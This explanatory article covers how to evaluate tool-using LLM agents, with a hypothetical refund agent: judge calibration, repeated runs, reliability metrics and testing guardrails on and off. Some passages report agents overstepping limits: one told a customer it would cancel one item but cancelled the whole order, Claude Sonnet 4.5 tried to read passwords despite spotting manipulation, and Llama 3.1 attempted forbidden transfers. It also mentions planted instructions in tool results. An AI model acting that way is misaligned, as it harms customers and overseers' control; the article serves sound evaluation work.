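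The rules alone flagged only 31% of failed retail runs, because many failures produce no error message. In one run, every tool worked, but the agent told a customer that it could cancel just the garden hose in her order and then cancelled the whole order. LiteTrajEval identified the cancellation as the error. AgentRx, an earlier method that makes several model calls per run, instead picked a step where the agent had sent a message and a tool call together, which broke the agent's instructions but had nothing to do with the lost order.

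Phan and colleagues compared the two methods on 44 failed runs of general tasks and 29 failed retail runs. The table shows the results with both methods using GPT-5-mini.

| Measure | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures located within three steps, general tasks | 45% | 83% |
| Failures located within three steps, retail | 59% | 82% |
| Cost for all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Time for all 73 runs | 4.4 hours | 31 minutes |

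They also tried three other judge models. They put the overall gain on the general tasks at roughly 20 to 35 percentage points, although the best result was 38 points ahead. On retail, they put the gain at up to 23 points. The cheapest judge model reduced the cost to $0.11.

The savings are convincing, but the reported gains in accuracy probably overstate LiteTrajEval's advantage. The percentages leave out runs in which a method reported no failure. With those included, LiteTrajEval's weakest judge model located 17 of the 31 retail failures, against 16 for AgentRx. The measure also does not penalise extra guesses, and in the garden hose case LiteTrajEval named three steps while AgentRx named one.

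Every run in the comparison had failed, so the results don't show how often LiteTrajEval would report faults in a good run. A shop could use it to diagnose failures that other checks have found, but would have to test it on successful runs before using it to decide which runs failed.

### Calibrating a judge against people

Before relying on an LLM judge, a team needs to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a good procedure, in which three experts independently labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts had exactly the same information as the judge; otherwise, a disagreement might only mean that one side had seen more.

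Suppose employees of the shop label 200 replies as acceptable or not, and the judge grades the same replies. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People accept** | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| **People reject** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 174 of 200 replies, or 87%. It accepts 144 of the 150 good replies, a sensitivity of 96%, but rejects only 30 of the 50 bad ones, a specificity of 60%. You can't tell from the 87% alone that the judge accepts two in five bad replies.

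The shop then releases a new version of the agent to testers, and the judge accepts 80% of 1,000 new replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting such a figure with a formula from medical testing:

True rate ≈ (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.56 ≈ 71%

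Their 95% confidence interval, which allows for uncertainty about the judge as well as the sample, runs from about 62% to 80%. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected 80% would run from 78% to 82%, which is far too narrow and centred on the wrong number. More than half of the uncertainty in the corrected figure comes from having only 50 bad replies in the calibration set, so labelling more bad replies would help the shop more than labelling more good ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

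The correction assumes that the judge is as good at spotting the new version's mistakes as the old version's. If the new agent makes subtler mistakes, the shop has to calibrate again. The formula is also unreliable for a very poor judge, because the denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the calibration set is small, and that diagnosing a poor judge doesn't fully solve the problem.

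Each rubric item needs its own calibration. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the same judge agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness to the evidence and 81% about usefulness.

Human graders make mistakes too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), human graders gave their own verdicts and then saw an LLM judge's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The judge had probably found real mistakes, but some graders may have deferred to it, so a team should collect independent verdicts before showing graders the judge's reasoning.

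### How judges fail

Judges often accept runs that people reject. Rosset and colleagues tested a widely used judge for agents that operate websites. With GPT-4o, it accepted 45% of the runs that people had marked as failures. With the newer GPT-5.2, this fell to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. The researchers' redesigned judge accepted only 1% of failed runs on the same data and 8% on a second set, but it still rejected about a third of the successful runs. For the refund agent, that may be a good tradeoff, because an employee can review a rejected run but might never look at an accepted one.

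Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their judge's improvement to better rubrics. Language models that write rubrics tend to add requirements that aren't in the task. They also write overlapping criteria, so an agent can lose points several times for one mistake. If a model writes the rubric while reading the run, it tailors the criteria to what the agent did. The model should therefore write the rubric from the task alone, and a person should check the rubric against the required outcome.

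Grading tool calls is difficult even for strong models. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by comparing their grades for tool-call plans with a program's. When requests were vaguely worded and the judges had no reference answer, alignment with the program was only about 77% to 82% for all six, where random grades would average 50%. The program is strict about the order of calls, so a judge's alignment falls if it rightly accepts a different order. Even so, these results are a strong reason to check tool calls with rules wherever possible.

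Giving a judge a correct path doesn't always help. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by 3.9 points on average, and the judge tended to penalise plans that ordered the steps differently but worked equally well. On the harder requests, its alignment was the same with a reference from an unrelated task as with the right one. A tester who gives a judge an example path may therefore bring back the problem of allowing only one path.

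A panel of judges did not help much either. On the hard requests without a reference, all six together scored 79.5%, slightly below the best single judge, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Asking a judge to reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. In one pairing of judge and agent, a rubric with separate marks for tool choice, arguments, order and coverage scored 4.8 to 6.5 points higher than a free-form prompt. In a second pairing, the rubric gained less on easier requests and lost 0.8 points on the hard ones, so a team has to test even the rubric on its own traces.

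## Repeating and disturbing runs to measure behaviour

Rules and rubrics grade one run at a time. Even if the refund agent handles a cracked kettle correctly once, it may skip `read_policy` when the next customer reports the same problem. It may also go wrong if that customer makes typos or the payment service is slow. To find out, a tester has to repeat runs and then disturb them.

### Why one run per task says little

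In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Although nothing changed between attempts, each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

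Repeated runs differed even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which word is most probable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences led to different ways of solving the task. Lowering the temperature can also reduce accuracy. In the same scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

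Suppose two agents are equally good and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of this experiment. If a tester runs each agent on the benchmark once, the two scores will differ by at least 3 points by chance about 16% of the time. If the tester averages five runs of each agent, that falls to about 0.2%.

Smaller differences take more runs to detect. For one coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a particular model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, while telling apart agents that share a model takes roughly 39 to 113. A team that only rewords its agent's instructions is probably looking for a small difference, which 20 runs may not show, and detecting rare violations takes many more runs.

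### At least one success, or success every time

Testers summarise repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with independent runs:

pass@4 = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999

pass^4 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656

Pass@4 suits a programmer who can test four attempts at a piece of code and keep one that works. The shop can't discard a wrong refund, because the money has already left its account. It needs pass^4, the chance that four customers with the same cracked kettle all get the right refund.

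In practice the tester doesn't know the true success rate and has to estimate both figures from m runs, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle correctly in nine of ten runs. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 126 of them avoid the failed one, so pass^4 is 126/210 = 0.60. Every choice of four includes a success, so pass@4 is 1. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.9⁴ = 0.656, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

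With several tasks, the tester has to calculate these figures for each task and then average them. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured figures are closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

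### Four dimensions from safety engineering

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, measures more than whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. The researchers looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four recurring concerns.

- **Consistency.** A system should behave the same way under the same conditions. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to be deterministic.
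- **Robustness.** Performance should not collapse when conditions get worse. Aviation engineers test sensors at extreme temperatures and in turbulence.
- **Predictability.** People should know when and how a system is likely to fail. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could.
- **Safety.** The worst failures should be the rarest. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

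Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't apply this definition to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive or what its operating conditions are. They describe their twelve metrics as a first step for comparing agents while researchers work on those questions. The metrics cover ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks.

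| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Path, by frequency | Whether runs use each kind of action equally often |
| Consistency | Path, by order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and the number of calls stay stable |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
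| Robustness | Environment | How much survives when field names or date formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much survives when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence goes with 80% success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident in runs that succeed |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
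| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs without a violation |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that averaging doesn't obscure rare but serious failures.

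### One worked case for each dimension

#### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. If the refund agent succeeds in four of five runs, p is 0.8 and the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give 0.04, and five give 1. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

With few runs, the formula scores an erratic agent too high. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because runs rarely split evenly between successes and failures, and five runs can't.

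Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, describes a mistake in an earlier version of the formula. That version gave a task 0 unless all its runs agreed, so four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. Outcome-consistency scores from the first version of the study are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

#### Robustness

Robustness = accuracy with the disturbance / accuracy without it, capped at 1

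If the refund agent handles 90 of 100 ordinary requests correctly and 81 of the same requests after rewording, its prompt robustness is 0.81/0.90 = 0.90. A much worse agent that gets 40 right both times scores 1, so the ratio means little without the agent's accuracy.

#### Brier score

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (The usual Brier score omits the "1 −", so lower is better.) Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence after each of five runs, and four succeed. The squared errors are 0.01 for each success and 0.81 for the failure. They average 0.17, so the score is 0.83. If the agent had reported 30% confidence in the run that failed, it would have scored 0.974.

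An agent can get a high Brier score even if its confidence doesn't distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed. If it succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, it scores 0.84. At 95% success and 95% confidence, it scores about 0.95. The score therefore tends to rise with accuracy, even if the agent's confidence never helps an employee decide which refunds to check.

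#### Safety

Safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and only the worst violation in each run counts. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that the model's compliance in simulated airline customer service was 0.359, so 64.1% of runs contained a violation. Its harm score was 0.300, so the average severity was 0.70. Safety is then 1 − 0.641 × 0.70 ≈ 0.551.

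### How the experiment worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. They also used the 26 tasks without known errors from the airline part of the τ-bench benchmark.

1. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.
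2. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, imitating hurried users who type in lower case, abbreviate and make mistakes.
3. They injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.
4. They changed names and formats without changing the meaning, for example `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and 14:00 to 2:00 PM.
5. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
6. GPT-4o read the traces and looked for violations, such as wrong payments and missing identity checks.

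Some models may have been run three times per task instead of five. Claude 3 Haiku's published accuracy on the 26 airline tasks is 20.5%, which matches 16 successes in 78 runs (three per task). No whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that percentage. The accuracy figures for three of Google's four models also fit 78 runs and not 130.

According to the tracker, agents could find GAIA's answers in a stored file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and file paths revealed which benchmark they were taking. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

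### Reliability rose less than accuracy

In the tracker, average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but average overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

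Part of this gap comes from how the metrics work. An old model that fails nearly everything gets a high score for outcome consistency, which leaves a better model little room to improve. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76 on the airline tasks with an accuracy of 20.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.66 with an accuracy of 71.8%, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models. Most companies would still prefer Gemini. A flat reliability line next to a rising accuracy line is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the separate metrics are more informative.

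Consistency was weak even in recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an outcome consistency of 0.79 on the airline tasks, which would mean mixed results on six of the 26 tasks if each was run three times. Scores also varied by type of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

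Rewording a request reduced accuracy more than simulated technical faults did. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy when the wording changed but 97% when tools failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, with 88% and 100%. The drops were smaller on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search.

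Calibration improved clearly, particularly in Claude models, but models' ability to tell successful runs from failed ones did not improve consistently. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying successful runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 for predictability on GAIA and 0.82 on τ-bench. It would have scored about 0.84 on both if it had reported 80% confidence every time. A shop that planned to send only low-confidence refunds to an employee should first check that the agent gets those refunds wrong more often than the others.

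Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. That is a direct warning for the refund agent, although the percentages may not hold for current models. In late November 2026, the tracker still covered 15 agents and listed Claude Opus 4.8 as not yet evaluated. It had no results for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* or any other model released after May 2026, so the study does not show whether the newest agents have closed the gap.

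#### The faults were mild

The high scores for fault robustness are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. According to the study's pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent receives an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. At a 20% fault rate, the agent therefore receives an error in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. With five calls per run, about nine in ten of the refund agent's runs would have no visible fault.

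Ninety percent of the faults are obvious ones, such as timeouts and server errors, and the other 10% are malformed, incomplete or empty responses. None is a believable but wrong value, a type of fault that agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* noticed much less often.

In this pseudocode, a faulty call never reaches the tool, so the test can't reproduce the refund agent's most expensive fault, in which a payment goes through before the error arrives. The shop has to write its own test for that fault.

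The environment test has a similar limit, because it changes how data looks but not what it means. It would show whether the refund agent can read a delivery date in a new format, but not what happens when `find_order` starts returning the dispatch date under the same name. To test that, the shop has to change the meaning of the data and check whether the agent or a guardrail detects the change.

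### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable by marking correct runs as failures. Cuadron and colleagues, in *SABER* (2025), found contradictory booking policies in τ-bench's airline tasks. In some retail tasks, the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file. Cuadron's team found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

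| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 50 airline tasks | The 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| Predictability | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Predictability changed the most. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and reports 95% confidence looks overconfident. Consistency can't reveal a wrong key, because an agent that gives the right answer five times and is marked wrong each time still gets a perfect consistency score. Across the other agents, consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean tasks.

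Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, has since corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks in *𝜏³-Bench*, with many of the fixes coming from outside audits. Results from before and after these corrections are not comparable. A team that writes its own tests will make similar mistakes, so when a capable agent fails the same case in every run, someone should check the expected answer before attributing the failure to the agent.

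### Objections to the measures

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, since it would be consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on refunds for bundled goods, the shop can send those to an employee. It can't do this with an agent that fails at random.

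In their blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its reliability stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They don't expect reliability to keep improving in a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If it did, they say, agents would reach full reliability in about three years.

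The objection partly holds well before an agent reaches perfect accuracy. An agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81 for outcome consistency, however its failures are spread over the tasks, and one with 99% accuracy scores at least 0.96. But high accuracy on one wording of a request does not guarantee high accuracy on other wordings, and it does not limit the damage when the agent fails, so sensitivity to wording and the severity of failures would still need separate tests.

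Varied behaviour can also be desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that can take several paths may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of the framework can leave out any dimension that conflicts with their goals, and they suggest dropping path consistency where flexibility is useful.

The shop should probably take that advice. Suppose one run calls `verify_identity` before `find_order`, and another reverses them. Changing one five-call path into the other takes two edits, so the runs score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 for order, although both are acceptable. A low score might justify reading some traces, but it is not a failure. The rule that all three checks come before payment already covers the part of the order that matters.

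The safety scores depend on an LLM judge, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation. They plan to add measures that people have validated or that need no judge. Judges make mistakes, and the way this judge's scores are converted into severity levels also makes violations look milder. The judge's instructions define a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the calculation counts those scores as medium, with half the weight. The finding that most violations were low or moderate in severity may partly reflect this conversion.

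The last objection is that each benchmark used only one scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that results could be quite different with other scaffolds, and they plan to test Claude Code and Codex. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect accuracy. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists scores of 33% and 42% for the same model in two scaffolds, and its *Claude Code* page lists 78% in a third. Nobody has shown that reliability varies as much, but a shop shouldn't assume that a model will score the same in its own scaffold as on the tracker.

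The methods are easier to reuse in other settings than the scores. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts most of these measures for testing agents in finance, including repeated runs, controlled disturbances and the accuracy of an agent's confidence. It keeps the results separate and requires testers to set a minimum for them before the runs begin.

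## Testing the whole system with guardrails on and off

Testers usually run an agent with its guardrails on, because that is how customers will use it. If no wrong refund goes out in such a test, either the agent never tried to make one or the guardrail stopped it. To find out which, a tester has to run the same tasks with the guardrail off, on a copy of the shop's systems so that no real money moves.

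The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect several hundred `issue_refund` calls, each with the shop's records and the history of the run up to that point. Label each call as permitted or forbidden, and run the guardrail on them without the agent.
2. Run the agent on a fixed set of tasks with the guardrail off.
3. Run the same tasks with the guardrail logging only, so that it records a verdict on every call but lets them all through.
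4. Run them again with the guardrail blocking.
5. In each setting, count completed tasks, tasks completed without a violation, attempted violations, executed violations, false blocks and recoveries after a block.

The model, prompts and starting records stay the same throughout, and the tester repeats each task several times in every setting.

### The guardrail alone

A tester should label each call in its context, because the same request can lead to a harmless call in one run and a forbidden one in another. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies violations that look harmless because the deciding facts are missing from the conversation, as with the stranger's order number. Wu and Gong first labelled whole cases, then read all 600 traces from five models and changed 32 of the labels (5.3%).

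False blocks need a definition too. The labelling instructions in *ActPlane* (2026) limit them to cases where the guardrail intervened, so an agent that chooses a different harmless approach on its own doesn't add to the total. The shop also has to decide beforehand whether a forbidden call that the guardrail holds for an employee to review counts as caught. That choice reversed five conclusions in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026).

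The labelled calls should resemble the shop's own. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in one curated set but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in tool results. Llama Guard 3's false-block rate was similar on both, at 9% and 10%.

A guardrail with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 refund calls and 1% of them break policy. The guardrail blocks 90% of the calls that break policy and 2% of the calls that follow it.

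| | Breaks policy | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| **Allowed** | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 blocked calls, or 31%, are true violations, and 10 violations get through. On a test set where half the calls are forbidden, about 98% of the same guardrail's blocks would be correct. Test sets often have roughly that balance. In Yang's, for example, the correct verdict was "block" for 560 of 1,119 actions. The two error rates measured on such a set can also apply to the live shop, but the share of correct blocks can't.

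If violations became ten times rarer, only about 4% of blocks would be correct. Halving the false-block rate to 1% would raise the share of correct blocks from 31% to 48%. Catching 99% of violations instead of 90% would raise it only to 33%, but would let one violation through instead of ten. The better improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If every forbidden refund is for $60, the guardrail saves the shop $5,400. If an employee needs five minutes to review each blocked call, the reviews take 24 hours, and 198 customers wait for money they are owed.

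### Off, logging only and blocking

The next table shows illustrative results for the refund agent, with 1,000 runs in each setting.

| Runs | Off | Logging only | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 900 | 902 | 890 |
| Completed without an executed violation | 855 | 860 | 886 |
| Attempted violation | 60 | 57 | 61 |
| Executed violation | 60 | 57 | 6 |
| False block | None possible | 20 (flagged only) | 18 |
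| Completed after a correct block | None possible | None possible | 40 of 55 |

Blocking reduced completed tasks from 900 to 890. But in 45 of the 900, the agent had paid the right amount without making the required checks first. Tasks completed without a violation rose from 855 to 886, partly because the agent made the missing checks after being blocked.

The logging-only runs let the shop read the 20 flagged calls before a false block affects any customer. They also show whether the guardrail software changes the agent's behaviour just by running, for example by slowing down every call.

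*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a real experiment that added protections to one agent a layer at a time. The stricter layers blocked more of the requested work, but the share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose. Only the last layer's gain, 11.3 percentage points, had a confidence interval that excluded zero (0.2 to 23.7).

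*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) used all three settings to test six models in regulated fields such as finance and law, mostly with requests for data that the agent should not release. Neither logging nor blocking significantly changed how often the models attempted forbidden calls. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 10 to 13 points, so blocking may still have had a small deterrent effect. Blocking did reduce how often personal data from a forbidden call reached the reply, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model.

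Cartagena and Teixeira also made 3,887 runs with legitimate requests, and their rules flagged 3.8% of them. Some of those flags look correct. In one run, the agent had to check a single setting, found it, and then requested the whole configuration. A tester should read such cases before counting them as guardrail errors.

### Why attempts and executions need separate counts

A guardrail can hide an agent's bad behaviour. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the request was a manipulation attempt. It still tried to read four passwords and keys, on the grounds that the access controls would either allow or block it. The guardrail blocked the calls, so a count of executed violations would be zero for that run.

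Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, asked models to transfer money under a limit of $1,000 per transaction. On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the environment blocked such transfers. A bank that checked only its ledger would have seen no violations in those runs. When the environment allowed forbidden transfers, Llama 3.1 completed one or more in 41% of runs. The two figures come from separate runs, so the difference between them is not the share that the guardrail stopped. Llama 3.1 is also an old model.

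*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, illustrates the same problem. Because of an error in the test script, some sets of runs were done only with a blocking check on. The check kept their rate of executed violations at zero whatever the agents did, so only the blocked attempts, which were rare, gave any information about the agents.

Whole-system tests can also miss a weak guardrail if the agent rarely makes requests that should be blocked. In the earlier example, the refund agent made only two early requests in 300 runs, and the guardrail blocked both. A guardrail that catches only half of such requests would still block both a quarter of the time (0.5² = 0.25). To test the guardrail properly, the shop needs the labelled calls or a mock model that requests the payment straight away.

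### What happens after a block

A blocked agent can correct its call, give up or keep trying. Sankar and colleagues compared no guardrail, a guardrail that returned only a notice that the call had not run, and one that also returned the broken rule and a hint. In simulated customer service, they found at least 33 executed violations without the guardrail and none with it. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail, 68.9% with the bare notice and 70.9% with the rule and hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% is not significant.

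The explanation also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. Success rates were much higher in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), where 52 of 68 airline runs and 108 of 131 retail runs with a blocked call still succeeded. But a run can succeed because the agent drops a request that the customer was never entitled to, which Sankar and colleagues don't count as a recovery. A tester should report both the recovery rate and the success rate for runs with a blocked call.

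Elkoussy and Perez found that agents repeat a blocked call unchanged less than 1.1% of the time when the rule concerns the order or number of calls. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about six extra tool calls with blocking and warnings turned on.

The effect of guardrails on completion varies greatly with the task. In *NOMOS* (2026), a guardrail made an airline agent more consistent, raising the ratio of pass^5 to the single-run success rate from 0.51 to 0.67. On tasks where legitimate work can look exactly like an attack, the same kind of guardrail reduced completion by up to 76 points. Sankar and colleagues also tested a read-only setup, which cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% but reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

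### GuardianAgentBench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Vectara, tested six models in three agent frameworks that developers use in real products: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara's own. The benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in customer service, email, calendars, finance, business data and internal company knowledge. In 182 of them, the testers altered a tool's response, for example by returning an error, leaving out data or adding malicious instructions. An LLM judge compared each run's answer and tool calls with a reference, and the run passed only if both were correct. The judge agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

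The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 in Vectara's framework, scored 74.8%. Changing the framework changed each model's average score by less than four points. This effect was much smaller than in the scaffold comparisons in earlier sections, perhaps because most scenarios needed only one to three rounds of tool calls. Opus 4.5 scored 82.3% on scenarios with one round and 51.2% on those with seven.

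The most common failure in every model was leaving out a required call, which accounted for 36% to 57% of failures. Calling tools in the wrong order accounted for at most 4.4%, and Naik and colleagues conclude that models have largely mastered the order of calls. The benchmark is weak evidence for that, because skipping a check before acting counts as a missing call rather than an ordering error, and because the researchers removed scenarios with several equally valid paths.

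They then added three guardrails to LlamaIndex. One checks that a call's arguments are valid and fit the context, one detects when the agent has skipped a required tool, and one detects redundant or irrelevant calls. If any check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can retry up to twice. After that, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

The guardrails raised the scores of all six models by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the prompt changed the scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points. With Opus 4.5, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into passes and 2 of 429 passes into failures, which raised the pass rate from 74% to 79%.

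Chance probably explains few of the 30 recoveries, because random variation would also have turned more passes into failures. A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered all three guardrails, generated the scenarios and judged the results. The guardrails may have steered the agent towards behaviour that the same model rates highly, so the experiment needs repeating with a different judge.

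The 0.5% "false positive rate" (2 of 429) also doesn't measure how often guardrails wrongly block individual calls, because a scenario still counted as a pass if the agent succeeded on the retry. The refund shop therefore can't use 0.5% in place of the 2% in its base-rate calculation. Naik and colleagues also don't report attempted and executed violations separately, so their results are better evidence of help with ordinary mistakes than of policy enforcement.

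### Scoring completion under policy

Several benchmarks now give credit only when an agent both completes the task and follows the rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses such a measure and compares it to "Completion Under Policy", from the benchmark ST-WebAgentBench. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) divides failures into three kinds: the agent fails safely, fails and breaks a rule, or completes the task by breaking a rule. It treats the last kind, "unsafe success", as the most critical.

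The most recent example is *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce benchmark of 555 business tasks. It tested 16 systems, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Each task has its own checks on actions, arguments, order, reply and records, and the agent must pass all of them. A forbidden call counts against the agent even if the tool rejects it. In one run, the reply, the actions and their order were all correct, but the agent had checked out twice, and only the customer's doubled loyalty points revealed the duplicate.

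Scores ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems obeyed all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%. In about a quarter of these runs, the agent did nothing forbidden but failed at least one other check. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leader, averaged 85.5% over three rounds but passed only 78.2% of tasks in all three.

Coding agents show the opposite gap. In *ANCHOR* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of tasks in one scaffold but met every constraint on the checklist in only 19.0%. It therefore completed at least 24.6% of tasks while breaking at least one constraint. More capable systems tended to do better on both measures.

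### Switching safety principles on and off

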